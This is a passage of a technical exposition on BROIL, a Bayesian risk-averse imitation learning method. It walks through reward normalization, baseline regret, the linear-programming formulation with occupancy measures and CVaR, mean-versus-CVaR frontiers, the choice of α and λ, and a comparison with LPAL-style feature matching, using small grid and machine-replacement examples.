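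Giving reward weights unit length also doesn't equalize how much the choice of policy matters. In a never-ending task where every cell is either white or red, the weights (−0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both have length 1. The first vector gives every cell the same reward, so all policies are equally good, whereas the second makes the choice of cells matter a great deal.

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with offset and scale together. Their robot has to decide when it has seen enough demonstrations, and a threshold in raw reward units would mean little to its user. They divide the policy loss by the gap between the optimal policy and a policy that acts at random:

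normalized loss = (V* − V^π) / (V* − V^random)

A constant added to all returns cancels in each difference, and a common factor cancels in the ratio. A loss of 0.1 means the policy falls short of the optimum by a tenth of that gap.

BROIL could use the negative of this quantity in place of return or baseline regret. V* and V^random are fixed for each sample, so the expression stays linear in the policy's feature counts. The drawback is that a sample under which all policies do almost equally well can then weigh as much in the tail as one under which a mistake is disastrous.

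### When the demonstrator is a bad yardstick

The regret form doesn't make the agent repeat the demonstrator's mistakes. Suppose the demonstrator had started in the top right corner and wandered around by the left column, crossing six white cells for a white count of 5.30. The agent's detour has a white count of 3.71. Its baseline regret is +1.59 under the ordinary and severe-red samples and +6.35 under costly steps, so it beats the demonstrator under every sample. The improvement is safe because every sample gives white cells a negative reward.

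Measuring return relative to the demonstrator also gives a guarantee if the agent can follow the demonstrator's policy from the same starting states and knows that policy's feature counts exactly. The demonstrator's policy then has zero regret under every sample, so the best BROIL score is at least zero. At λ = 0, the agent therefore does at least as well as the demonstrator on average over the worst samples. Petrik and colleagues use the same argument to guarantee a policy no worse than the existing one, provided the true dynamics are in their uncertainty set. BROIL's guarantee does not cover the grid example, where the agent and the demonstrator start in different cells. The demonstrator reached the exit through two white cells. From the agent's start, the two-cell route crosses red and the all-white route takes four cells, so all the regrets in this example are negative.

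Measuring regret against a poor baseline can hide absolute harm. The earlier posterior with only the ordinary and severe-red samples, at probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, gives an example. If the baseline policy walks from the top right corner straight through red, the shortcut has zero regret under both samples, while the detour has a regret of about −1.3 under the ordinary one. At λ = 0 and α = 0.9, the regret form therefore selects the shortcut, which has a one in ten chance of a return of −11.45, while the return form selects the detour.

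This failure is less likely if the baseline comes from the same demonstrations as the posterior. Under severe red with β = 1, stepping down into red is about 2,300 times less probable than stepping left, so a demonstration of the shortcut would almost eliminate the severe-red sample from the posterior. The failure is more likely when β is small, or when the baseline is an existing policy that was not used in the inference.

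Having few demonstrations also makes the baseline noisy. Suppose the demonstrator in the centre crosses red on one trip in ten. Then there is a 59% chance that five demonstrations contain no crossing. If they contain none, the estimate overstates the demonstrator's return by 0.95 under severe red and by 0.05 under the ordinary sample. Like the constants above, this error doesn't change how policies rank by mean regret, but it can change which samples are in the tail.

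Guarantees for estimated feature counts need far more data than a typical user has. Brown and Niekum tested Syed and Schapire's bound on grids with 81 cells and eight features. After one demonstration, the bound on policy loss was 142.59, although the loss in that task cannot exceed 20. Lowering the bound to 0.94 would take 23,146 demonstrations. The actual errors are probably much smaller than such a bound, but a user with only a handful of demonstrations has little way to confirm this.

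Brown and Niekum measure each policy against the optimal policy for each sampled reward function. This avoids the noisy baseline and also works with partial demonstrations. In the grid example, the detour does better by this measure, with a worst loss of 6.09 against 7.74 for the shortcut. But the demonstrator's own policy no longer scores zero, so the chosen policy is not guaranteed to do at least as well as the demonstrator.

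## Solving for the policy by linear programming

Finding the policy with the highest score requires searching over all policies, including those that choose actions at random. The return is awkward to optimize over action probabilities because the probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Brown and colleagues therefore describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. This turns BROIL into a linear program, which maximizes a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard solvers find its exact optimum in polynomial time.

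### Occupancy and the flow constraints

The occupancy of a policy is the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s:

u(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)]

The indicator 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds at step t and 0 otherwise. In the nine-cell grid, an agent that starts in the top right corner and takes the shortcut with probability 0.8 has these occupancies:

| Cell | Move | Occupancy |
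|---|---|---|
| Top right | down | 0.80 |
| Top right | left | 0.20 |
| Red | down | 0.95 · 0.80 = 0.76 |
| Top middle | down | 0.95 · 0.20 = 0.19 |
| Centre | down | 0.95² · 0.20 = 0.18 |
| Bottom middle | right | 0.95³ · 0.20 = 0.17 |

Not every list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy of some policy. An agent cannot spend all its time in the most rewarding cell unless it can get there and stay there. The flow constraints express this with one equation per state:

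Σ_a u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′)

The left side is the total occupancy of state s. The right side adds the probability p₀(s) of starting in s to the discounted arrivals from all states. For the red cell, the equation is 0.76 = 0 + 0.95 · 0.80.

Conversely, any non-negative u that satisfies these equations belongs to a policy, and dividing by the total for each state recovers it:

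π(a | s) = u(s, a) / Σ_b u(s, b)

In the top right corner, the formula gives back the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. In a state the agent never reaches, such as the bottom left cell, it gives 0/0, and the choice of action there has no effect on the score. A user who wants sensible actions in every state can give every state a positive starting probability, but this changes the objective, because the return is then an average over all starting states.

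The return under reward sample i is the sum of its rewards weighted by occupancy, Rᵢᵀu, where Rᵢ lists the reward of every action in every state. The same u applies to all samples because the reward function does not affect where an action leads. For the posterior with ordinary, costly-steps and severe-red samples, the occupancies in the table give returns of −2.68, −9.97 and −9.90, respectively.

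With a single reward function, maximizing Rᵀu under the flow constraints is a standard way to solve a Markov decision process. The dual is an equivalent program that solves for the value of each state, with one variable per state. The occupancy version suits BROIL because the return under every sampled reward function is linear in the same variables.

### Building the program

The mean return, Σ pᵢ Rᵢᵀu, is already linear in u. CVaR is not, because the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula contains the positive part (σ − Rᵢᵀu)₊. To remove it, Brown and colleagues introduce a shortfall variable zᵢ for each sample, with two constraints:

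zᵢ ≥ σ − Rᵢᵀu and zᵢ ≥ 0

The objective subtracts the shortfalls, so the solver makes each zᵢ as small as these constraints allow, and that is exactly the positive part. The full program for return is:

maximize λ Σ pᵢ Rᵢᵀu + (1 − λ) · (σ − Σ pᵢ zᵢ / (1 − α))

over u, σ and z, subject to

- Σ_a u(s, a) − γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′) = p₀(s) for every state s
- zᵢ ≥ σ − Rᵢᵀu for every sample i
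- u ≥ 0 and z ≥ 0

For baseline regret, each return drops by the demonstrator's estimated return under the same sample:

maximize λ Σ pᵢ (Rᵢᵀu − wᵢᵀμ̂_E) + (1 − λ) · (σ − Σ pᵢ zᵢ / (1 − α))

over u, σ and z, subject to

- the same flow constraints
- zᵢ ≥ σ − (Rᵢᵀu − wᵢᵀμ̂_E) for every sample i
- u ≥ 0 and z ≥ 0

One can drop the demonstrator's term from the mean, but not from the shortfall constraints.

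With S states, A actions and N reward samples, the program has SA + N + 1 variables, S equations and N inequalities, and it also requires u and z to be non-negative. The grid has eight cells apart from the exit, with four moves in each, so with three samples its program has 36 variables, eight equations and three inequalities.

On larger problems, the N inequalities can take up most of the memory, since each involves all SA occupancies. A grid of 3,600 cells with four moves and 2,000 samples would need 28.8 million reward entries. If the reward is linear in a few features, one can add the feature counts μ = Φᵀu as extra variables and write each return as wᵢᵀμ. With two features, the sample constraints then contain 4,000 weights.

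*Supplementary Materials for Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) has a sign error in the standard form of the BROIL linear program. It prints σ + Σ pᵢzᵢ/(1 − α), where the plus should be a minus. The error appears in all three versions of the program there and in the appendix of the preprint, but the main text has the correct sign. With a plus, larger shortfalls would raise the score. Because the constraints put no upper limit on zᵢ, the score could then grow without bound for any λ below 1, and the program would have no solution. The code that Brown and colleagues released for their experiments presumably uses the minus sign, since a solver could not have produced their policies otherwise.

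### Why one occupancy is enough

The program is small because a single occupancy vector describes the agent's behaviour under every reward sample. This works only if the agent knows the transition probabilities, one unknown reward function holds throughout the task, and the agent never observes the rewards it collects.

Under these conditions, the agent gains nothing from remembering its past. A policy that depends on the whole history also has an occupancy that satisfies the flow constraints. Normalizing this occupancy gives a stationary policy, which depends only on the current state and has the same return under every sample. If the agent could observe the damage on its first red cell, it could update the posterior and change course, and the best policy would depend on what it had observed.

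When the transitions are uncertain, each sample of the dynamics has its own flow constraints and its own occupancy uᵢ. The agent must still use the same action probabilities under all of them:

uᵢ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σ_b uᵢ(s, b)

The right side multiplies two unknowns, so the problem is no longer linear. Lobo and colleagues found that optimizing the blend of mean and CVaR is NP-hard in this setting.

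One way to keep such problems manageable is to change the objective. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, use a nested risk measure, which applies CVaR at every step as if the unknown model were drawn afresh from the posterior each time:

V(s) = max over a of CVaR[r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)]

With the nested measure, the value of a state depends only on the values of the states that follow, so repeated updates converge to the solution, and some deterministic policy is optimal. But the measure is more pessimistic than CVaR of the whole return, which BROIL uses, because it can combine the worst parts of different reward functions. For the three reward samples in the grid at α = 0.9, the nested measure would assign the shortcut −4 for its white cell, from the costly-steps sample, and −11 for its red cell, from the severe-red sample. The discounted total is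 −14.45, although the shortcut's return is no lower than −11.45 under any single sample.

For a similar reason, BROIL does not need rectangularity, an assumption behind many tractable methods for uncertain transitions. Rectangularity lets the worst case vary independently from state to state. In BROIL, all red cells share one weight in each sample.

CVaR over chance outcomes is a different problem, in which the agent knows the reward but wants to avoid unlucky runs. The shortfall then applies to the total reward of each run, not to an expected return, and occupancy doesn't contain enough information to compute it. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 0 or 10, and the agent then chooses between an action worth 0 and one worth 10. Two agents both choose the action worth 10 half the time. The first decides by another coin toss and gets a total of 0 in a quarter of runs. The second chooses the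 action worth 10 only when the first toss gave 0, so its total without discounting is always 10. Both agents have the same occupancy, but the average total over the worst quarter of runs is 0 for the first agent and 10 for the second.

An agent that manages this kind of risk has to keep track of the rewards it has received so far. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method by Bäuerle and Ott (2011) that adds a running record of these rewards to the state. The record can take any value in an interval, so even a small grid problem has infinitely many states. Muni and colleagues round the record to a finite set of values and bound the resulting error.

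### Why the best policy may be random

In ordinary planning, some deterministic policy is always optimal. The linear program has an optimum at a corner of its feasible region. Because there are S equations, one per state, a corner has at most S positive occupancies, which means one action for each state the agent reaches.

BROIL adds N constraints, which allow more occupancies to be nonzero. A corner has at most S + N nonzero variables, including the amounts by which samples' returns exceed σ. One of these variables is σ, and each sample whose return differs from σ adds another, either its shortfall or its excess. If m samples have a return exactly equal to σ, at most S + m − 1 occupancies can be nonzero. The policy can therefore use up to m − 1 actions in total beyond the first in each state. Randomizing is useful when it makes the returns under several bad samples equal.

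In the grid, the mixture with the best CVaR of return at α = 0.9 takes the shortcut about 80% of the time. Its return is −9.94 under both costly steps and severe red.

The pessimistic reweighting of the posterior gives another view of this result. For a fixed policy, the score is the lowest mean return over all permitted weights q. Because the mean return is linear in q and in u, one can swap the order of the two optimizations:

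best score = max over u of min over q of Σ qᵢ Rᵢᵀu = min over q of max over u of Σ qᵢ Rᵢᵀu

The best BROIL policy is thus also optimal for an ordinary reward function, the mean under the least favourable weights. In the grid, those weights are 0.56 on costly steps and 0.44 on severe red. The average penalty for red is then 2.85 times that for white, the ratio at which the two routes tie. Every mixture of the routes is optimal for this averaged reward, but only the 80% mixture achieves the best BROIL score, so ordinary planning with the averaged reward is not enough to find it.

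Randomizing protects the agent only on average. On any one trip the agent takes a single route, and if that is the shortcut and red is severe, it gets the full −11.45. BROIL doesn't count this as risk because it averages over the random choice of route before measuring risk. For a task the agent performs once, a user may prefer a deterministic policy, but requiring one adds integer variables, so the problem is no longer a linear program.

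### Run times

Brown and colleagues timed the linear program on a laptop with an Intel i7-7700 processor, using the standard solver in SciPy, a Python library. Solving a 60-by-60 gridworld, with 3,600 states, took 119.34 seconds on average.

Further tests varied the size of a machine-replacement problem, in which a factory decides at each stage of a machine's ageing whether to replace parts. One series used up to 5,000 states with 200 reward samples, and another used up to 5,000 samples with 100 states. Average running times over 20 trials stayed below 300 seconds in the first series and 400 seconds in the second. Neither series combined a large number of states with a large number of samples. With two actions per state, the largest cases had 2 million and 1 million reward entries, whereas 5,000 states with 5,000 samples would have 50 million.

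These times exclude drawing the reward samples, which can take far longer. The program also needs a finite set of states small enough to list. A NeurIPS reviewer of Brown and colleagues' paper objected that SA variables are too many in large state spaces and asked for a version with a parametrized policy, which PG-BROIL later provided.

For comparison, Brown and colleagues cite a CVaR method that takes two hours on a gridworld of similar size. That method, from Chow, Tamar and colleagues' *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015), minimizes the CVaR of cost over chance outcomes, with no uncertainty about the reward. It has to track a changing risk level along each run, which BROIL does not, so the two times are weak evidence about which algorithm is faster. Comparing BROIL with ordinary planning for the mean reward would be more informative, since it would show how much computing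 time the N extra constraints add.

The slower method can also select a suboptimal action. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau et al., 2023) gives a small example in which the method estimates a CVaR of 100 for the action it selects, although the true value is 0 and a better action is available. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) traces the failure to a gap between the value the method computes for a policy and that policy's actual CVaR.

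### The optimism of a finite sample

BROIL's solution is exact for the listed reward samples, but if the posterior is continuous, the samples only approximate it. This is an example of sample average approximation, a stochastic programming method that replaces a distribution with a finite sample.

The approximation makes the score look too good on average. Write S(π) for a policy's score under the full posterior and Ŝ(π) for its score on the samples, and suppose each sample is a fair draw from the posterior. Then

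E[max over π of Ŝ(π)] ≥ max over π of E[Ŝ(π)] ≥ max over π of S(π)

The first inequality holds because the solver selects the policy after the samples are drawn, which favours policies whose worst reward functions are missing from the samples. The second holds because the CVaR estimate also contains a maximum over σ, which is fitted to the same samples.

The effect can be large when the tail contains few samples. Suppose a policy's return has a standard normal distribution across the posterior, so that its true CVaR at α = 0.95 is −2.06. With 20 independent samples, the tail is just the worst sample, and the estimate averages −1.87. If the agent chooses among ten such policies with independent returns, the highest of the ten estimates is above −1.14 half the time, even though all ten policies are equally good.

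With 2,000 samples, the estimate for one policy has a standard error of about 0.06, and the highest of the ten estimates is typically near −1.98. At α = 0.99, which Brown and colleagues use for machine replacement, only 20 of the 2,000 samples fall in the tail, and the standard error rises to about 0.10.

The number of features also affects how far a policy can exploit gaps in the list. A policy's return depends only on its feature counts, so there is little room to do this with two features and much more if every state-action pair has its own reward.

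The usual remedy is to draw a second set of reward samples and compute the finished policy's mean and CVaR on those. The policy was not fitted to them, so only the small error from estimating σ remains. Brown and colleagues do not mention a second set when they compare BROIL with other methods. But their gridworld experiment uses two features and 2,000 samples, so any advantage BROIL gained from reusing its samples was probably slight.

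## The trade-off curve between mean return and tail risk

A single run of BROIL gives one policy, so the user does not learn how much mean return they would lose with a slightly more cautious one. Solving the linear program for a range of λ gives a family of policies. Plotting each policy's mean return against its CVaR gives a curve known in finance as the efficient frontier.

### Efficient policies

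One policy dominates another if its mean return and its CVaR are both at least as high and at least one of them is higher. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy dominates it. From an efficient policy, the agent can raise the mean only by lowering the CVaR, and vice versa. A user who cares only about these two numbers has no reason to pick an inefficient policy.

For any λ strictly between 0 and 1, BROIL's solution is efficient, because a policy that dominated it would have a higher score. At λ = 0 and λ = 1, ties can make the solution inefficient. If several policies share the highest mean, the solver may return any of them at λ = 1, including one with a lower CVaR than the others. Solving twice avoids this, first for the highest mean and then for the highest CVaR among the policies that reach it. At λ = 0, the order is reversed.

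Conversely, every efficient pair of mean and CVaR is optimal for some λ, because the mean is linear in the occupancy u and CVaR is concave in u. CVaR is concave because it is the minimum of the linear functions Σ ξᵢ Rᵢᵀu over the permitted weights ξ.

Averaging the occupancies of two policies therefore gives a third policy whose mean is exactly the average of the two means and whose CVaR is at least the average of the two CVaRs. The achievable pairs, together with all pairs that are worse, form a convex region. Through any point on the edge of a convex region runs a straight line that has the whole region on one side. At an efficient point this line has the form

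λ · mean + (1 − λ) · CVaR = constant

for some λ between 0 and 1, and no achievable pair has a higher score at that λ.

The slope of the line shows that one unit of mean return is worth λ/(1 − λ) units of CVaR. At λ = 0.8, for example, BROIL gives up one unit of mean return only if CVaR rises by at least four units.

Investors use the same construction. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) finds the frontier between the mean and the CVaR of an investor's final wealth by combining the two into a single objective with an adjustable weight.

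### Why the curve has corners

With a finite list of reward samples, the permitted weights ξ form a polyhedron, so CVaR is the minimum of finitely many linear functions. The flow constraints make the set of occupancies a polyhedron too, so the frontier is a chain of straight segments. In *Efficient Portfolio Optimization with Conditional Value at Risk*, Ogryczak and Sliwinski contrast such polyhedral risk measures, which lead to linear programs when outcomes are discrete, with the variance in Markowitz's original portfolio model.

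The trade-off rate between mean return and CVaR is constant along a segment, so only one value of λ makes the interior of the segment optimal. At every other λ, the best pair is at a corner. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the solution stays at one corner over a range of values and then jumps to the next.

### Two actions and four reward samples

A small example shows the jump. An agent makes a single choice between two actions, and four reward samples are equally likely:

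| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 2 | −4 |
| Action B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

At α = 0.75, the tail is the single worst sample. If the agent takes A with probability x, its return is 4x under samples 1 to 3 and −4x + 4(1 − x) = 4 − 8x under sample 4. Hence

mean = 1 + x

CVaR = min(4x, 4 − 8x)

| x | Return, samples 1–3 | Return, sample 4 | Mean | CVaR |
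|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always B) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 3 | −2 | 1.75 | −2 |
| 1 (always A) | 4 | −4 | 2 | −4 |

CVaR is highest where 4x equals 4 − 8x, at x = 1/3, where it reaches 4/3. This is better than either action achieves alone. The agent then has the same expected return under every sample, so it bears no risk from not knowing the reward. This mixture dominates action B, even though B looks like the safe choice.

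The frontier runs from x = 1/3 to x = 1, and it is a single straight segment. Along it, the score is

λ(1 + x) + (1 − λ)(4 − 8x)

which changes by λ − 8(1 − λ) = 9λ − 8 per unit of x. The score therefore falls with x if λ is below 8/9 and rises with x if λ is above it. Below x = 1/3 the score always rises. So the solution is x = 1/3 for every λ below 8/9 and x = 1 for every λ above. A user who moves λ from 0.88 to 0.89 changes the worst return from 1.33 to −4, whereas moving it from 0 to 0.88 changes nothing.

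The position of the jump depends on α. At α = 0.5, the tail contains the two worst samples. For x above 1/3, these are sample 4 and one of the others, so CVaR is (4 − 8x + 4x)/2 = 2 − 2x. The score changes by λ − 2(1 − λ) = 3λ − 2 per unit of x, so the jump occurs at λ = 2/3.

If the agent may not randomize, the region is no longer convex, and a sweep over λ can miss efficient policies. In the example, a third action C with returns 2.4, 2.6, 2.6 and −2 would have a mean of 1.4 and a CVaR of −2. None of the three actions would dominate another, so C would be efficient among deterministic policies. But A or B would score higher than C at every λ, because C's pair lies below the straight line between theirs.

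### Finding all the corners, and the points between

Sweeping λ in equal steps to draw the curve wastes computation, because many values can give the same policy. In the example, the eleven values 0, 0.1, …, 1 give only two different policies. The gridworld curve in Brown's (2020) dissertation, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which contains an early version of BROIL, has only four points for all λ from 0 to 1.

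Using the corners already found to choose the next λ takes less computation. The user first finds the two ends of the curve, then computes the λ at which they have equal scores and solves the program there. If the solution scores higher than the ends, it is a new point on the frontier, and the user repeats the step between that point and each end. Otherwise, the frontier between the ends is a straight segment. In the example, both ends score 4/3 at λ = 8/9 and no solution scores higher, so three programs are enough to find the whole curve, apart from extra solves to break ties. If each new solution is a corner, a curve with four corners, counting its ends, takes seven programs.

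To reach a point inside a segment, the user can put a floor under CVaR instead of weighting it:

maximize Σ pᵢ Rᵢᵀu

subject to σ − Σ pᵢ zᵢ / (1 − α) ≥ c

together with the flow constraints and shortfall constraints of the original program. The problem stays linear, because the floor is a single extra inequality. In the example, a floor of c = 0 gives x = 1/2 with a mean of 1.5, and a floor of −2 gives x = 3/4 with a mean of 1.75. No policy can meet a floor above 4/3, so it helps to solve for λ = 0 first to see how high the floor can go.

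*Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) developed this approach for investors and tested it on a portfolio of S&P 100 stocks. It also allows several floors at different tail levels, so the user can shape the distribution of outcomes. A robot's owner could, for instance, set one floor for the worst 10% of reward samples and a lower one for the worst 1%. Each additional tail level adds another σ and N more shortfall variables.

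A linear programming solver also outputs the rate at which mean return falls as the floor rises. In the example with c = 0, the mean falls by 1/8 per unit increase in the floor. This rate equals (1 − λ)/λ, so the floor corresponds to λ = 8/9, the value at which the two corners score equally in the weighted version.

The floor also makes the policy less sensitive to small errors in the reward samples. Suppose the bad return of action A is −5 instead of −4. The return under sample 4 becomes 4 − 9x, the mean becomes 1 + 0.75x, and the jump moves from λ = 0.89 to λ = 0.92. At λ = 0.9, the probability of A falls from 100% to 31%. With a floor of 0, it falls only from 50% to 44%.

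### The machine-replacement experiment

Brown and colleagues drew the curve for a four-state version of the machine-replacement problem, which is common in research on robust planning. They also used this version to time the linear program. Replacing parts is expensive, but letting a machine age without new parts may damage it, at an uncertain cost. The states are stages of normal ageing, and in each one the factory can replace parts or do nothing. The machine is equally likely to start in any state, and γ is 0.95.

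This experiment has no demonstrations, so the reward samples come from a prior. The cost of replacement has a normal distribution. The cost of doing nothing has a gamma distribution, which is skewed towards high costs. As the machine ages, the tail of this distribution gets longer, although its mean stays low. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions and optimized return rather than baseline regret, with α = 0.99.

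At λ = 1, the factory never replaces parts because doing nothing has a lower expected cost. As λ falls, it starts to replace them with some probability. At λ = 0, it always replaces them in state 4, the oldest, and replaces them with some probability in states 2 and 3.

The action with the lower mean cost can have the higher tail cost. As an illustration, suppose the cost of doing nothing follows an exponential distribution (a special case of the gamma) with mean 1, and the cost of replacement follows a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.1. Doing nothing costs 0.5 less on average. But averaged over the worst 1% of each action's cases, doing nothing costs 5.6 and replacement costs 1.77.

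The randomization in states 2 and 3 is probably diversification. If the costs vary independently, a sample with one extreme cost usually has the others near their normal levels. A policy partly exposed to each cost therefore has less tail risk than one fully exposed to a single cost.

Brown and colleagues report that the policies on the curve give up a little expected return for a large improvement in CVaR, and that all policies with λ below 1 have much smaller tails than the risk-neutral one. They do not quantify either result in the text.

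An exact solver guarantees that CVaR improves as λ falls. The favourable trade-off at the start is also partly guaranteed. The frontier is concave, so the first step away from the risk-neutral end improves CVaR at least as much per unit of mean return given up as any later step. The size of that improvement depends on the cost distributions, which Brown and colleagues chose so that doing nothing has a low mean cost and a long tail. The experiment illustrates the objective well, but it gives little idea of how much mean return a real factory would have to give up to reduce tail risk.

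The curve is also least certain at its cautious end. With the exponential cost above, an average over the worst 20 of 2,000 samples has a standard error of about 0.3. Before relying on such a curve, a user should recompute it for the same policies on fresh reward samples.

### Choosing α

Javed and colleagues used values of α from 0.9 to 0.96 in their later experiments, depending on the task. They found that λ had little or no effect on the agent's behaviour when α was 0.8 or lower, although they don't name the tasks or give measurements.

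The reweighting of the posterior suggests a reason. It can multiply a reward function's probability by at most λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α). Even at λ = 0, where this limit is highest, it is only 5 at α = 0.8, compared with 20 at α = 0.95. If the reward functions that make the risk-neutral policy dangerous have a total probability of 2%, they count for at most 10% at α = 0.8, which may be too little to change the decision.

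However, 0.8 is not a general threshold. In the example with four samples, λ makes a difference whenever α is above 0.25. In the nine-cell grid with probability 0.9 on the mild red weight and 0.1 on the severe one, the agent takes the detour for these values of λ:

| α | Detour if λ is below |
|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | never, or only very close to 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 or more | 0.95 |

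The severe weight has a probability of 10%, so it still makes up a large part of a 20% tail. Javed and colleagues' finding may reflect rarer dangers in their reward distributions or difficulty training the policies.

The last row of the table covers all values of α from 0.9 upwards because the tail then lies within a single reward sample. Javed and colleagues kept only 20 samples in experiments where the agent learned rewards from preferences. If those samples are equally probable, α = 0.95 means planning for the single worst sample, and α = 0.9 means planning for the worst two.

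### Choosing λ

Brown and colleagues give no procedure for setting λ. They warn against defaulting to λ = 0, even where mistakes are dangerous, because an agent that ignores expected return can become far too cautious. Their example is a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

The λ values that Javed and colleagues report are of little help to a new user. They present results for λ = 0.8 on a simulated trash-collecting robot and λ = 0.3 on an Atari boxing game because those values performed best, but someone who doesn't know the true reward can't select λ this way.

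Alternatively, a user can choose λ by deciding how far to distrust the posterior. A user who thinks the posterior may understate the probability of a bad reward function by a factor of up to 3 can set the upper limit on the reweighting to 3 and solve for λ. This gives λ = 0.89 at α = 0.95 and λ = 0.5 at α = 0.8. The two settings are not equivalent, because λ is also the lower limit on the reweighting, but the calculation shows that the same λ is much more cautious at a higher α.

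A floor on CVaR is easier to explain than λ if the return has meaningful units, such as the factory's costs. Rewards inferred from demonstrations have no such units, especially after rescaling to length 1. With baseline regret, zero is a natural floor because it represents the demonstrator's own performance, provided the agent could follow the demonstrator's policy from the same starting states.

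The user can also compare the policies directly. When the curve has only a few corners, a factory manager can compare "never replace parts" with "always replace them in the oldest machines" without choosing a value of λ. Neither Brown and colleagues nor Javed and colleagues tested whether people can choose well in any of these ways.

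## Comparison with maximin feature matching

Most of the cautious imitation methods before BROIL had no setting like α or λ. They used maximin, which picks the policy with the best worst-case performance over a set of reward functions. Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with one such method, linear programming apprenticeship learning (LPAL), and with a risk-neutral method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Both of these comparison methods grew out of the older idea of feature matching.

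### Feature matching

An agent that collects every feature in the same amount as the demonstrator earns the same return, whatever the reward weights are. Abbeel and Ng built their method on this fact, and a close match is enough. If the Euclidean distance between the agent's and the demonstrator's feature counts is at most ε, then for all weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1,

|μ(π)ᵀw − μ_Eᵀw| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

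Their algorithm keeps a list of policies. At each step, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the largest margin, and adds the optimal policy for those weights. When the largest margin is ε or less, some random mixture of the listed policies has feature counts within ε of the demonstrator's. The weights it finds may differ from the demonstrator's true weights.

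The guarantee requires good estimates of the demonstrator's counts. With k features, it holds with probability 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations is at least

2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

For two features, γ = 0.95, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 7,000 demonstrations in a task where no return can exceed 20.

The bound on the difference in return also means that an agent that matches a poor demonstrator can't do much better or worse than the demonstrator.

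### Beating the demonstrator when the signs are known

Syed and Schapire (2007) showed in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* how an agent can do substantially better than its demonstrator by using knowledge of which features are good and which are bad. The user codes every feature so that more of it is better, and the unknown weights are then non-negative and sum to 1.

The agent's advantage over the demonstrator is now a weighted average of its margins on the individual features, so it is at least as large as the smallest margin. The best policy by this criterion achieves

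v* = max over π of min over j of (μⱼ(π) − μ_E,ⱼ)

Syed and Schapire solved this as a repeated game between the agent and an opponent that keeps shifting weight to the features on which the agent does badly. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the game with a single linear program, LPAL:

maximize B over u and B, subject to

- the flow constraints and u ≥ 0
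- B ≤ μⱼ(u) − μ̂_E,ⱼ for every feature j

If the agent can follow the demonstrator's policy, v* is never negative, and neither is the best score in BROIL's regret form. If v* is positive, the agent beats the demonstrator by at least v* under all permitted weights, apart from errors in estimating the demonstrator's counts.

In the nine-cell grid, for example, the demonstrator might start in the top right corner, like the agent, and take a clumsy route left, down to the centre, right into red, and then down to the exit. Both features are penalties, so the margin is how much less the agent collects than the demonstrator.

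| Policy | White count | Red count | White margin | Red margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 2.85 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 1.00 | 0.95 | +1.85 | −0.09 |
| Detour | 3.71 | 0 | −0.86 | +0.86 |
| Shortcut 47% of the time, else detour | 2.44 | 0.45 | +0.41 | +0.41 |

LPAL picks the mixture. However the total penalty of 1 is divided between white and red, the agent beats the demonstrator by 0.41.

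LPAL was also faster than the fastest version of the repeated game. In Syed and colleagues' test on a 256 by 256 grid, LPAL took 589 seconds on a desktop computer, compared with 1,470 seconds for the repeated game.

Its weakness is that it ignores everything except the smallest margin. Syed and colleagues showed this in a driving simulator with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Each of their three demonstrators was optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two. They then scored the learned policies under 10,000 randomly drawn weight vectors:

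| Demonstrator optimal for | Demonstrator's mean return | LPAL | Repeated game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

In all three cases, the demonstrator is optimal on one feature, so no policy can beat it on that feature and v* is zero. Every policy that is at least as good as the demonstrator on all three features is then an optimal solution to the linear program, and the solver may return a mediocre one. Syed and colleagues also attribute such results to poor tie-breaking. BROIL breaks such ties by mean return whenever λ is above 0.

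### The version that BROIL was tested against

Brown and colleagues did not assume that the signs of the features are known. They let the weights be positive or negative, as long as their absolute values sum to at most 1. The set of such weight vectors is called the L1 ball. LPAL's objective then becomes

max over u of min over ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 of (μ(u) − μ̂_E)ᵀw

For a given policy, the worst weights in the ball put everything on the feature with the largest difference in counts, with the sign that hurts the agent. The inner minimum is therefore minus the largest absolute difference, and the problem becomes

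minimize over u: maxⱼ |μⱼ(u) − μ̂_E,ⱼ|

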